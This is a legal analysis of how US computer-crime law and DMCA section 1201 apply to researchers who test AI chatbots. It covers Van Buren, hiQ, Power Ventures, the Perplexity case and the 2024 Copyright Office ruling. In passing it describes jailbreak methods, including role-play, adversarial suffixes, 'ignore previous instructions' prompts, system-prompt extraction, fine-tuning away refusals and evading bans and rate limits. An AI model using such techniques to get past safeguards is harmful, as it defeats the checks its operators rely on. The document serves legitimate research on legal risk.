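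Other courts do not have to follow *Sandvig*, but researchers have relied on it. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), an audit of YouTube's recommendations, cites the ruling in its discussion of legal risk but says it is unclear whether the audit's methods involved unauthorized access.

### *Van Buren* and the "gates" test

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected most of the argument that breaking terms of use can be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login for a law enforcement database. In an FBI sting, he took money to look up a license plate. His department allowed searches only for police work, and prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his authorized access by breaking that rule. The Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research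 Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court held that people do not violate the CFAA by accessing information for an unauthorized purpose if they have permission to obtain it for some other purpose.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote the opinion, called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot access a computer, and either can or cannot access particular areas within it, such as files, folders or databases. The gate to the police database was up for Van Buren, so his reason for using the database did not matter. According to an analysis published by JD Supra, one of Barrett's arguments from the structure of the statute was that the gates test treats "without authorization" and "exceeds authorized access" alike, while the government wanted to read limits on purpose into only the second phrase.

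The Court left open whether a gate must be technical, like a password, or can be a limit in a contract or policy, as Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* notes. A company might try to exploit this by rewording its terms to forbid access to anyone who intends to test its safeguards, instead of forbidding the testing itself.

Elsewhere in the opinion, the Court criticized that kind of distinction as arbitrary, since criminal liability would depend on whether an employer had phrased a rule as a limit on use or on access. EFF, the digital rights group, takes this to mean that companies cannot easily turn a breach of terms into a crime through clever drafting. That reading fits the Court's reasoning, but a lower court could disagree without contradicting the decision.

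### Access after permission is withdrawn

A company's direct order to stop puts a tester at greater legal risk than its general terms do. Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social media accounts in one place. Facebook users gave Power access to their accounts, and it used those accounts to promote itself to the users' friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and carried on.

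In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that breaking Facebook's terms did not by itself violate the CFAA, but that continuing to access the site after receiving Facebook's cease-and-desist letter did. Users' consent was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. The court compared this to a bank, which can turn away a man carrying a shotgun even if a customer has lent him the key to her safe deposit box.

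Facebook met the $5,000 threshold with the time its employees spent investigating and responding to Power. Courts may be less willing to count that time now, because the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* described the qualifying losses as technological harms. When X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the judge dismissed its CFAA claim along with its contract claim. X had counted the cost of investigating the center's access to its data, but had not alleged any corrupted or deleted data. An AI company that spent money only on investigating a tester could face the same objection.

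### *hiQ v. LinkedIn*

The dispute between hiQ Labs and LinkedIn shows that a company can struggle under the CFAA and still win under its contract. hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles and used it to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop, citing the CFAA, and began blocking hiQ's software. hiQ sued first and obtained a preliminary injunction, which let it keep collecting the information while the case went on.

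In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction in 2019 that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ's access to public profiles. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*, and in 2022 it reached the same result. The court reasoned that anyone with a web browser could see the profiles, so access did not depend on permission that LinkedIn could withdraw. It distinguished *Power Ventures* because Facebook had kept the data in that case behind a login. The court held only that hiQ had raised serious enough questions to keep the injunction, and did not finally decide whether hiQ had complied with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

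hiQ did worse on the contract. It had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, which prohibited scraping and fake accounts. In November 2022 the trial judge, Edward Chen, ruled that hiQ had broken the agreement by scraping profiles and by paying contractors who used false identities on the site. He left some of hiQ's defenses for trial, including whether LinkedIn had known about the scraping and waited too long to object. The companies settled the next month. hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, and it accepted that the fake accounts, which had reached pages behind a login, could support liability under the CFAA.

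A chatbot that anyone can use without an account resembles LinkedIn's public profiles, so a company would have difficulty calling a visitor's access unauthorized. Most serious testing requires an account or an API key. While a tester's account is open, she has authorized access, and *Van Buren* protects her from an unauthorized-access claim based only on her purpose. But she also accepted the terms when she opened the account, and *hiQ* illustrates how those terms can support a separate claim for breach of contract.

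### Who accesses the computer when software does the work

In 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered whether an AI company was responsible for access by its customers' software. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and then sued. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* to bar the assistant from Amazon and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected.

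The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court considered the assistant a tool, not a person, so the customer using it was the one accessing Amazon. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. FindLaw reported that Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

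The assistant's technical design mattered. It took screenshots on the customer's computer and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers sent back instructions. Cooley explains that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, whereas Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The judges left open whether a company with more control over its agent, or a direct connection to the website, might itself be accessing the site.

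This distinction could affect how researchers design large audits. If a university distributed a browser extension that let volunteers send test questions to a chatbot from their own accounts, it would be in much the same position as Perplexity. If it instead collected the volunteers' passwords and queried the chatbot from its own servers, its position would be closer to that of Power Ventures.

The ruling gives the volunteers less protection. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against the users themselves.

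### Prompts that produce banned outputs

Testing a downloaded model on one's own computer carries little risk under the CFAA, because the tester controls the computer. For a hosted model, the simplest case is a tester with a valid account who sends a prompt and receives an answer the company prohibits. *Van Buren* suggests that she does not violate the statute by using the ordinary input box for a forbidden purpose.

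Siva Kumar and colleagues reached a similar result for evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a system misreads it. In one example, researchers added harmless code from a game to ransomware, and the antivirus product Cylance classified the ransomware as safe. Siva Kumar and colleagues expected no liability, even in the courts that then read the CFAA broadly. But they assumed terms of service based on Google's, which did not forbid such attacks. Today's bans on jailbreaking would change their answer under the broad reading, but *Van Buren* has since rejected that reading.

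The law is less certain when an input overrides a system's instructions. Companies usually add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to what the user types. A tester might write "ignore previous instructions" to make the model reveal the system prompt or repeat private training data. Whether she has exceeded her authorized access depends on whether the system prompt and the training data are separate "areas" of the computer.

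Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* for two views of unauthorized access. Some passages suggest that a person has to enter a forbidden area. On that reading, a tester who only types prompts into the input box commits no violation, even if her prompts draw out restricted information. Other passages suggest that obtaining information from an off-limits area is enough, however it comes out. On that reading, getting past a safety filter might be a violation.

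Even the second reading is hard to apply to an answer that the model composes on the spot, such as a new racist joke, because the answer was not stored anywhere off-limits before the tester asked for it. The company has a better argument about a system prompt, which it wrote, stored and tried to hide.

In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, for violating the CFAA, the DMCA and its contract, among other claims. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and carried out dozens of prompt injection attacks. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), Pathway allegedly impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get around a restriction on non-medical use, then made the system reveal how it worked. Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. *Health Tech Startup Alleges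 Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reported that Pathway also accused OpenEvidence of creating accounts under false pretenses to benchmark Pathway's product.

OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway ended without a decision on the merits. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025, after its rival Doximity bought Pathway, and planned to pursue the allegations in a separate suit against Doximity. OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, soon afterward. Researchers might not have learned much from a ruling for OpenEvidence, because a court could have relied on the allegedly stolen credentials without ruling on the prompts.

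### Prompts that damage a system

Revealing a secret does not usually count as damage under the CFAA. The statute defines damage as harm to the "integrity or availability" of data or a system, and several courts have held that a leak alone does not qualify. Extracting a system prompt, for example, reveals information but leaves the system working as before.

A researcher could be liable if she intentionally disrupts the service for others. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a federal appeals court held that a union's flood of calls and emails could count as damage because it reduced a company's ability to use its own phones and email. Deliberately overloading a chatbot during an audit would raise the same problem, but slowing it by accident should not violate this provision, which requires intent to cause damage.

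Attacks that change how a model behaves are harder to classify. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that reprogramming an image classifier to do another task, such as counting squares, would count as damage. In 2024, Albert and colleagues, including three of the four 2020 authors, put more weight on other users, suggesting that liability was more likely if an attack lasted or altered the answers other people received. Most jailbreaks affect only the tester's own conversation, so they should usually fall outside the damage offense. Poisoning data that a company will use for training is riskier, because the effects can reach every user.

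Free speech law may also limit claims based on prompts written in ordinary English. In 2008 the Boston transit authority sued MIT students who planned a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free, arguing that the talk would transmit damaging information. The judge doubted that the CFAA covered speaking to an audience, but the case settled before he wrote an opinion on the point. Albert and colleagues argue that punishing someone for typing "Ignore your instructions" could restrict protected speech. They acknowledge that a court might instead treat the sentence as a command to a machine, which would have less constitutional protection.

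### New accounts and other people's data

Opening a new account after a ban is probably the riskiest common response to a company's enforcement. With a ban, as with Facebook's letter to Power Ventures, the company notifies a particular user that she no longer has permission. Anthropic's terms also forbid banned users to open another account, so she would have difficulty arguing that the ban covered only her old account. Using a false name would weaken her case further by suggesting that she knew the company would refuse her.

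She still has an argument under *Van Buren*'s "gates-up-or-down" test, because the company's system accepted her registration and gave her a working login. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* quotes legal guidance that researchers commit no violation when they use valid credentials "issued to you". But that guidance does not address credentials obtained by evading a personal ban, and the Ninth Circuit has not overruled *Power Ventures*. A court in California could well decide against her if the company proved enough loss to sue.

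If a tester finds a flaw that lets her read another user's conversations with a chatbot, her own login gives her no right to the area that holds them. The case for liability is strongest if she bypasses a check on who owns the data, and weaker if the company left the data open to anyone who guessed a web address. Prosecutors won a conviction on similar facts against Andrew Auernheimer, whose associate collected the email addresses of iPad owners from an unprotected AT&T server. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it did not decide whether the access was illegal.

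A tester can reduce the risk by creating two accounts, where the terms allow it, and trying to read one account's data from the other, so that she exposes only her own information. If she sees a stranger's data by accident, stopping at once gives her a better defense, because the offense requires intentional access. Reading hundreds more conversations to measure how widespread the flaw is would weaken that defense.

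### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022, the Department of Justice announced its policy of not charging good-faith security research. The policy is in section 9-48.000 of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines*, 2022). Prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge.

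Under a second part of the policy, which applies the reasoning of *Van Buren*, prosecutors should not bring charges merely because someone broke a website's terms. This part applies beyond security research, so it can also protect bias auditors. The department's examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, as researchers often do to test for discrimination.

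This second part also partly answers the question the Supreme Court left open. To charge someone with exceeding authorized access, the department requires that areas of the computer be divided by code or configuration, not only by contract. It gives the example of someone who is allowed to open one email account but knowingly reads other users' email. The protection is weaker after a direct order to stop, because the department treats people as unauthorized once they have received and understood a clear written notice withdrawing permission. A banned bias auditor who opens a new account therefore cannot rely on either part of the policy.

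The Justice Department's CFAA policy does not bind private companies, and Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) warned that security researchers could still face civil suits. The department can also change the policy without Congress. Albert and colleagues therefore see it as fragile protection, although it reduces the risk of federal prosecution while it is in effect.

### State computer-crime laws

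Every state has its own computer-crime law, and a state prosecutor can bring a case that federal prosecutors would decline. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) matters most to AI testers because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. It covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and takes, copies or uses data without permission. It also lets victims sue without having to show at least $5,000 in losses.

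The California statute may apply to people whom *Van Buren* protects. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit read it to cover someone who logs in with a valid password and then takes or misuses information, which is fairly close to what Nathan Van Buren did. An AI company could argue that a tester with a valid account did the same when she extracted its system prompt.

Courts do not always read the statute so broadly. In the Perplexity case, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's California claim for the same reason as its federal one, even though California defines "access" more broadly. It also treated the two statutes much alike in *Power Ventures*. A tester who receives only answers to her own prompts can also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic assign her their rights in those answers, which makes it harder to argue that she took them without permission.

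Washington State's computer-crime law excludes "white hat security research" from its definition of access without authorization, and defines such research much as the Justice Department defines good-faith research. Unlike the federal policy, the exclusion is part of the statute, so a defendant can rely on it in court. Both cover only security flaws, so a researcher who studies bias would need another defense.

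## When bypassing an AI safeguard counts as circumvention

Using prompts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules probably does not violate section 1201, the federal ban on circumventing digital locks. The Register of Copyrights took that view in 2024 after examining the techniques that researchers use on hosted models. She was more certain about some techniques than others, and courts can disagree with her. The legal risk is greater for extracting text that the company wrote and hid, and greatest for decrypting a model stored on a device.

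### The elements of the ban

Section 1201(a)(1) forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" protected by copyright (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*). A company that sues a tester under this section must identify a copyrighted work and a measure that effectively controls access to it, and must show that the tester circumvented the measure without the copyright owner's authority.

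Copyright covers computer programs, so a hosted AI system usually contains some protected works. However, copyright probably does not protect most of the answers the model writes.

A measure "effectively controls access" to a work if it ordinarily requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment," with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is the standard example. The measure does not have to be strong, because a law that covered only unbreakable measures would not help the owners who need protection.

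Circumventing a measure means descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure. Federal appeals courts disagree about what kind of permission makes this lawful. The Federal Circuit asks whether the owner allowed access to the work, while the Second and Ninth Circuits, which cover New York and California, ask whether the owner allowed the person to bypass the measure. The difference matters to a paying subscriber, who has permission to use a chatbot but usually not to bypass its safeguards.

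### Liability without infringement

A tester can violate section 1201 without infringing anyone's copyright. Judge Callahan (2010) explained for the Ninth Circuit in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* that Congress had given copyright owners a new right, separate from their older rights over copying, distribution and performance. Someone who unscrambles a film just to watch it circumvents a lock but does not necessarily infringe the copyright. A congressional committee compared circumvention to breaking into a locked room to get a book.

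The Federal Circuit had read the law more narrowly in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), in which a maker of garage door openers sued a company that sold compatible remote controls. The court required a connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement, and the manufacturer lost because it could not show one. No other federal appeals court had adopted that requirement by August 2024. A tester sued in California would probably face the Ninth Circuit's rule.

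That rule makes fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, less helpful to researchers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) concluded that AI research was likely noninfringing. But noninfringing research can still involve unlawful circumvention, and the Ninth Circuit left open whether fair use is a defense to circumvention.

Damages can also be larger than in a contract case. A company that wins under section 1201 can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving a loss. If a court counted every prompt in a large jailbreaking study as a separate act, the total could reach millions of dollars. Judges can reduce the award if the tester had no reason to think she was breaking the law.

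### The separate ban on tools

Section 1201(a)(2) forbids making, offering or supplying technology for getting past access controls, even if the supplier never uses it. The ban covers tools designed primarily for circumvention, tools with little other commercially significant use, and tools that the seller markets for circumvention.

The exemptions that the Librarian of Congress grants every three years do not apply to tools. The *Copyright Law of the United States* allows the exemptions as a defense only to the ban on the act of circumvention. A researcher with an exemption can therefore break a lock herself but may still face liability for giving other researchers the program she used.

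For AI testers, the ban on distributing circumvention tools mostly concerns software that generates jailbreaks automatically. Publishing such software would violate the ban only if the safeguards it defeats control access to a copyrighted work. The legality of the jailbreak itself depends on the same condition.

### *MDY v. Blizzard*: breaking a contract and breaking a lock

Blizzard Entertainment runs the online game World of Warcraft. Michael Donnelly's company, MDY, sold Glider, a program that automatically played the game's early levels. Blizzard responded with Warden, software that scanned a player's computer for such bots before allowing a connection and again during play. Donnelly changed Glider to avoid detection by Warden. By September 2008, MDY had sold 120,000 licenses and taken in $3.5 million.

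The Ninth Circuit held that players who used Glider broke Blizzard's terms but did not infringe its copyright, because Glider did not copy or alter the game's software. Judge Callahan reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by forbidding it in the license. By the same reasoning, a user who violates an AI company's ban on jailbreaking does not infringe copyright merely by breaking the contract.

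MDY still lost under the ban on tools because Warden controlled access to the live game, which the court treated as a copyrighted work in its own right. The live game was available only through Blizzard's servers. Warden did not control access to the game's code, images and sounds, since these were on each player's hard drive and the player could open them without encountering Warden.

With an AI safeguard, the company also has to say which work the safeguard protects, and a court has to ask whether the tester could already reach that work without defeating the safeguard.

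### Accounts and bans

A login page is the AI safeguard most like a traditional lock. It protects the programs that run the service, which users cannot reach without a password or an API key. The Register accepted that logins effectively control access to a work, and that a researcher who hacked a login could violate section 1201.

The researchers who wanted an exemption in 2024 described opening new accounts after a ban, as Reid Southen did when Midjourney banned him, or borrowing a colleague's account, rather than hacking logins. Most federal trial courts to consider the issue have held that using a valid password is not circumvention, even when the user has no permission to use it, because the password system is working as designed when it admits someone with the right password.

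The U.S. Register of Copyrights found that section 1201 does not inhibit research that uses new accounts or breaks a platform's terms, but she added in a footnote, "This is not an approval of this conduct." Evading a ban may still breach the contract or violate the CFAA.

NTIA (2024) reached the same conclusion about accounts. It warned that the opposite view would turn ordinary disputes between websites and their users into section 1201 cases, possibly criminal ones.

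### Rate limits and barriers against bots

A rate limit restricts how many requests a user can send in a given period. It takes effect only after the user has reached the service, so bypassing it lets her send more requests but gives her no new access to the software. NTIA relied on this point when it concluded that rate limits probably fall outside section 1201.

The Register gave a different reason, which was that rate limits do not require users to supply information or go through a process, only to avoid sending too many requests. She was firm about this but more cautious about two ways of getting around the limits. One is automated backoff, in which the tester's software waits longer after each error message. She considered this closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it. The other is rotating IP addresses, so that requests seem to come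 from different places. She wrote that this did not appear to be circumvention, based on what she called a "thin record". She cited a 2016 ruling that blocking traffic from certain internet providers did not effectively control access, because the defendants could still reach the site through others.

Her reason for excluding rate limits is hard to reconcile with *MDY*, which her chapter on AI research does not discuss. Like a rate limit, Warden required players to refrain from doing something, in its case running a bot, yet the Ninth Circuit held that its scan was a "process" under the statute. A company could cite *MDY* to argue that a system that counts requests is also a process. NTIA's reason is safer for testers because it does not depend on how the limit works.

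Circumvention is harder to judge when a barrier is designed to keep bots out altogether, which matters to a researcher who automates a chatbot's public website to test the filters that ordinary users meet. In 2007 a federal court in California found that Ticketmaster would probably prove that a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, controlled access to its copyrighted web pages. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt files. These files contain requests for automated software to stay away but do nothing to block it. A tester who ignores such a request is therefore in a much better legal position than one who builds a program to solve CAPTCHAs.

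### Input filters, output filters and trained refusals

An input filter checks a prompt before it reaches the model. It may look for banned words or use a second language model to check whether the prompt breaks the company's rules. An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and write system prompts with instructions for how the models should behave.

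It is hard to name a copyrighted work that these safeguards protect. A user who gets past an input or output filter receives a newly generated answer, not the code of the model or the filter. Two groups that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed the exemption partly for this reason, arguing that defeating a guardrail "does not provide any more or less access to the underlying copyrighted work."

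The U.S. Copyright Office did not settle which works researchers access, calling the evidence "thin." The Register noted that nobody had conclusively determined whether copyright protects AI models, and that users of hosted systems might never access the model itself.

She based her finding on the other elements. She concluded that guardrails do not effectively control access because users need no special information or process to get an answer. A "near infinite variety of prompts" will pass the filters. She also pointed out that the filters are unreliable. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing content even though nobody was trying to evade them. The point about reliability is weaker, since the Ninth Circuit does not require an access control to be strong.

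The Register was less certain whether jailbreaking would count as circumvention if guardrails did control access. She wrote that it "does not seem to qualify" because the system appeared to process a jailbreak like any other prompt. In one of her examples, a chatbot refused a question about malware but answered it as part of a role-play. She thought adversarial suffixes came closest to traditional circumvention. These are strings of seemingly random text that make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. But she wrote that even a suffix "may not" bypass the model's training any more than a clever prompt does.

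Researchers can also weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose. The Register considered the original safety training unlikely to be an effective access control, partly because harmless fine-tuning can undo it by accident.

These findings apply more clearly to a test for racist jokes than to a test for copyright infringement. Suppose an output filter stops a model from reproducing chapters of a novel, and a researcher bypasses the filter to show that the model memorized them. She has now accessed a copyrighted work. But the definition of an access control refers to the copyright owner's authority, and the novelist may have had no role in the filter. A court might also decide that the filter did not meaningfully control access to the novel, because the researcher could have bought the book.

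### Hidden instructions, model weights and encrypted models

NTIA disagreed with the Register about system prompts. If a developer trains a model not to reveal its system prompt, NTIA considered it circumvention for a researcher to obtain the prompt with a jailbreak. The Register replied that jailbreaking "as described in the record" was unlikely to fall within section 1201. She did not separately analyze extracting a system prompt, so that case is less settled than the others.

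The company has a stronger argument when a jailbreak reveals its system prompt than when one produces racist jokes. Its employees may have written the prompt, and a long one could be original enough for copyright. The tester can answer that the company never set up a process for authorized users to read the prompt, so the safeguard does not fit the statutory definition of an access control. She can also argue that she tricked the system without breaking it. In 2012 a federal court in New York held that using deception to reach copyrighted material was not the kind of circumvention Congress had in mind. OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway could have tested these arguments, but it ended before the court ruled on them.

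It is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights. If it does, breaking into a company's servers to copy them would probably involve circumvention, along with several more serious offenses. Estimating some of the weights from the model's answers is harder to call circumvention, because the tester reconstructs them without accessing the company's stored copy.

The clearest case involves a product that the tester owns. Some phone apps contain an encrypted AI model that runs on the phone. Section 1201 names decryption as an example of circumvention. If copyright protects the model or the program around it, a researcher who decrypts the model to study its behavior therefore needs the copyright owner's permission or an exemption. The 2024 findings offer her little help, because the Register limited them to hosted systems after receiving no examples of research on AI built into devices.

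### The legal weight of the 2024 findings

Industry summaries have reported that the Copyright Office cleared common techniques for testing AI. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) similarly quoted Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, as saying that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201." The Register was more careful, finding it "unlikely" that section 1201 would apply to the conduct described to her. She recommended against an exemption chiefly because she attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their platforms.

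Her findings are advice to the Librarian of Congress. The Library of Congress (2024) based its final rule on that advice, but denying an exemption does not create a right to use the techniques. AI companies can still sue, and judges will interpret the statute themselves. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, though they may find its reasoning persuasive.

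A tester who relied on the findings could still ask a court to reduce damages on the ground that she had no reason to believe she was breaking the law. Prosecutors must prove that a violation was willful, which would be difficult if the defendant had used a technique that the Register considered lawful under section 1201.

### The free-speech challenge

Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who looks for security flaws in widely used products, sued the government in 2016 over section 1201. He argued that fear of liability had kept him from investigating some devices and from telling people about vulnerabilities. The inventor Andrew Huang joined the suit because he wanted to sell a device for editing protected video.

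By the final appeal, Green and Huang had dropped their claims about their own projects. Green had obtained a security research exemption in 2018, and the courts had concluded that his planned book on circumvention would not violate the ban on tools. Huang had lost an earlier appeal because his device could have exposed most streaming video to piracy. Their only remaining claim was that section 1201 violated the First Amendment so broadly that no court could enforce it against anyone.

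In *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, Judge Pillard (2024) rejected that claim for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. She reasoned that the statute regulates conduct, not speech, and that most of its uses, such as stopping people from hacking into a music service, raise no free-speech problem. A right to make fair use of a work also does not include a right to access it by any means. A theater critic, for example, cannot ignore a ban on photography just because a picture would improve the review.

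The decision still allows an AI researcher to challenge section 1201 as applied to her own work. She would have a better argument than Huang, because a jailbreak often consists of ordinary sentences and creates no obvious risk of piracy. But the same court had already held that the statute is subject only to intermediate scrutiny, a fairly forgiving test, when it restricts circumvention regardless of any message it conveys. She would have to show that punishing her test burdened substantially more speech than the government needed to restrict.

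### The exceptions for security testing

Section 1201(j) contains a permanent exception for security testing. It allows a person to access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith, with authorization from the computer's owner or operator. The work must not infringe copyright or violate any other law, including the CFAA. Courts deciding whether the exception applies consider whether the tester used the results solely to improve the owner's security or shared them directly with the system's developer. Green considered the exception "both overly narrow and vague", so he asked the Librarian for a broader one.

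The temporary exemption for security research is broader than the permanent exception, since testers don't need permission to test a device they lawfully acquired and the exemption no longer depends on compliance with other laws. But only the permanent exception allows people to develop and share tools, and the tools must be for security testing that meets its conditions.

Both exemptions are limited to security flaws, so neither clearly covers tests for bias. NTIA argued that a biased or harmful answer could itself count as such a flaw, and that correcting it would make the system safer. It asked the Register to adopt that reading if she would not recommend a new exemption.

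The Register declined, but she did not reject the reading on its merits. She explained that nobody had asked to expand the security exemption through the proper procedure and that it was unclear whether the researchers had enough evidence to justify expanding it. She also doubted that the expansion would help them, since the exemption would still require an operator's permission to test a hosted system. A bias researcher could still offer NTIA's reading as a defense, though the Justice Department doubts that the exemption reaches that far.

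The operator's permission can help a researcher when somebody else owns the software. A hospital might license a diagnostic model, run it on its own computers and invite a researcher to test it. The hospital could authorize work on its computers, but it could not necessarily permit her to bypass the developer's locks. The temporary exemption could protect her if she were testing whether patient records could be stolen, but if she were testing whether the model missed more cancers in Black patients, she would have to persuade a court that such a disparity was a security flaw.

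## Why the Copyright Office blamed contracts and not the statute in 2024

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in October 2024 that AI companies, rather than section 1201, were holding AI researchers back. Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, found that the companies restricted research into biased and harmful outputs by controlling their own platforms and enforcing their terms of service, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change. She called this research "socially important" and thought copyright law probably allowed it. The Justice Department's computer crime section, Senator Mark Warner and NTIA had all supported protecting the researchers.

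### From bias to trustworthiness

The Office groups petitions for new exemptions into numbered classes, and AI research became Class 4. The class began with a 2023 petition from Jonathan Weiss, who wanted to let people circumvent access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". Weiss did not propose wording for the rule, file anything in the first round of comments, or speak at the hearing.

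The Hacking Policy Council, the bug bounty company HackerOne and OpenPolicy supported the petition but wanted a broader exemption. They pointed out that AI systems can also infringe copyright, produce sexual images or help someone impersonate a real person. The council and OpenPolicy also wanted the exemption to cover AI systems that do not generate content. Weiss endorsed the changes. A group of academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford joined in March 2024. The council had first called the research "alignment" research but switched to "trustworthiness", which the academics considered a broader and more common term.

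The supporters' evidence was much narrower than their proposal. Almost all of it concerned chatbots and image generators that companies host, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, nobody gave an example of section 1201 hindering research on other kinds of AI or on models that researchers had downloaded. Perlmutter therefore limited the class to generative AI systems that companies offer as online services. She accepted the change from bias to trustworthiness because researchers used much the same methods whatever harm they were looking for. In one study, researchers tried adversarial prompts on 13 kinds of forbidden content, from hate speech to legal opinions.

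Narrowing the class made her eventual conclusion more likely. The class now contained only services that another party runs and can block researchers from using, so the operator's control was bound to explain much of what had gone wrong.

### The opponents and the hearing

The Office's list of opponents included no AI developers. The opponents were ACT | The App Association, a trade group; the two groups that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and a coalition of film, music, video game and news organizations. The disc groups noted that manufacturers were building AI into players and televisions, and feared that people would use the exemption to break the copy protection on discs. That concern no longer applied once Perlmutter limited the class to online services.

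The opponents also argued that the petition was premature because Congress and federal agencies were still working out how to regulate AI. Their most effective objections were that the supporters had not identified a lock that researchers needed to break, and that the companies' terms of use were the real obstacle.

At the hearing on April 17, 2024, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council described how a researcher might have to circumvent an access control. In his example, a company notices the prompts of a researcher studying discrimination and suspends her account. She opens another with a new username, email address and credit card, and uses software to change her IP address. Geiger considered this circumvention because the suspension had cut her off from the company's software. Steven Englund, speaking for the entertainment and news groups, doubted that an exemption could revive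 projects that researchers had dropped for fear of breaking the terms of service. "[T]he Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability," he said (both quoted in NTIA 2024).

To obtain an exemption, the researchers had to persuade the Office that section 1201 covered their work, which meant arguing that some of it might be illegal. Their opponents came largely from industries that rely on section 1201, yet they argued that it did not apply. The researchers also asked the Office to say so explicitly if it concluded that the barriers they described were not locks under the statute. A clear statement would have reduced their legal risk even without an exemption.

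Geiger met with the Office again on August 14, with Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre representing the academics. In their summary of the meeting, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers agreed that terms of service are not locks, but argued that researchers faced several other barriers that were locks. They added that the Office had never required a lawsuit or a cease-and-desist letter before granting related exemptions. Perlmutter recommended against the exemption on October 18. The Librarian of Congress followed her recommendations in a final rule that took effect on October 28, according to the Federal Register.

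### The Register's argument

Perlmutter's reasoning had four steps:

1. The Librarian can grant an exemption only if section 1201 is harming lawful uses of copyrighted works, or probably will within three years.
2. The harms that AI researchers reported came from companies controlling their own platforms and enforcing their terms.
3. An exemption would not stop the companies from doing this.
4. The researchers therefore did not qualify for an exemption.

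Everyone accepted that the statute requires an adverse effect, but the statute does not specify how much of the harm section 1201 must cause when researchers face several obstacles. Perlmutter required the researchers to show that they could have gained lawful access "but for" section 1201, while NTIA thought it was enough that section 1201 "contributes meaningfully" to the chilling effect.

Perlmutter's test and NTIA's test give different results when a researcher has two reasons to stop. Suppose she drops a plan to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions because she fears both losing her account for violating the terms of service and being sued under section 1201, and either fear alone would have been enough. Under Perlmutter's test, neither section 1201 nor the terms of service caused her to stop, because the other would have stopped her anyway. NTIA's test avoids this odd result by counting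 both as causes.

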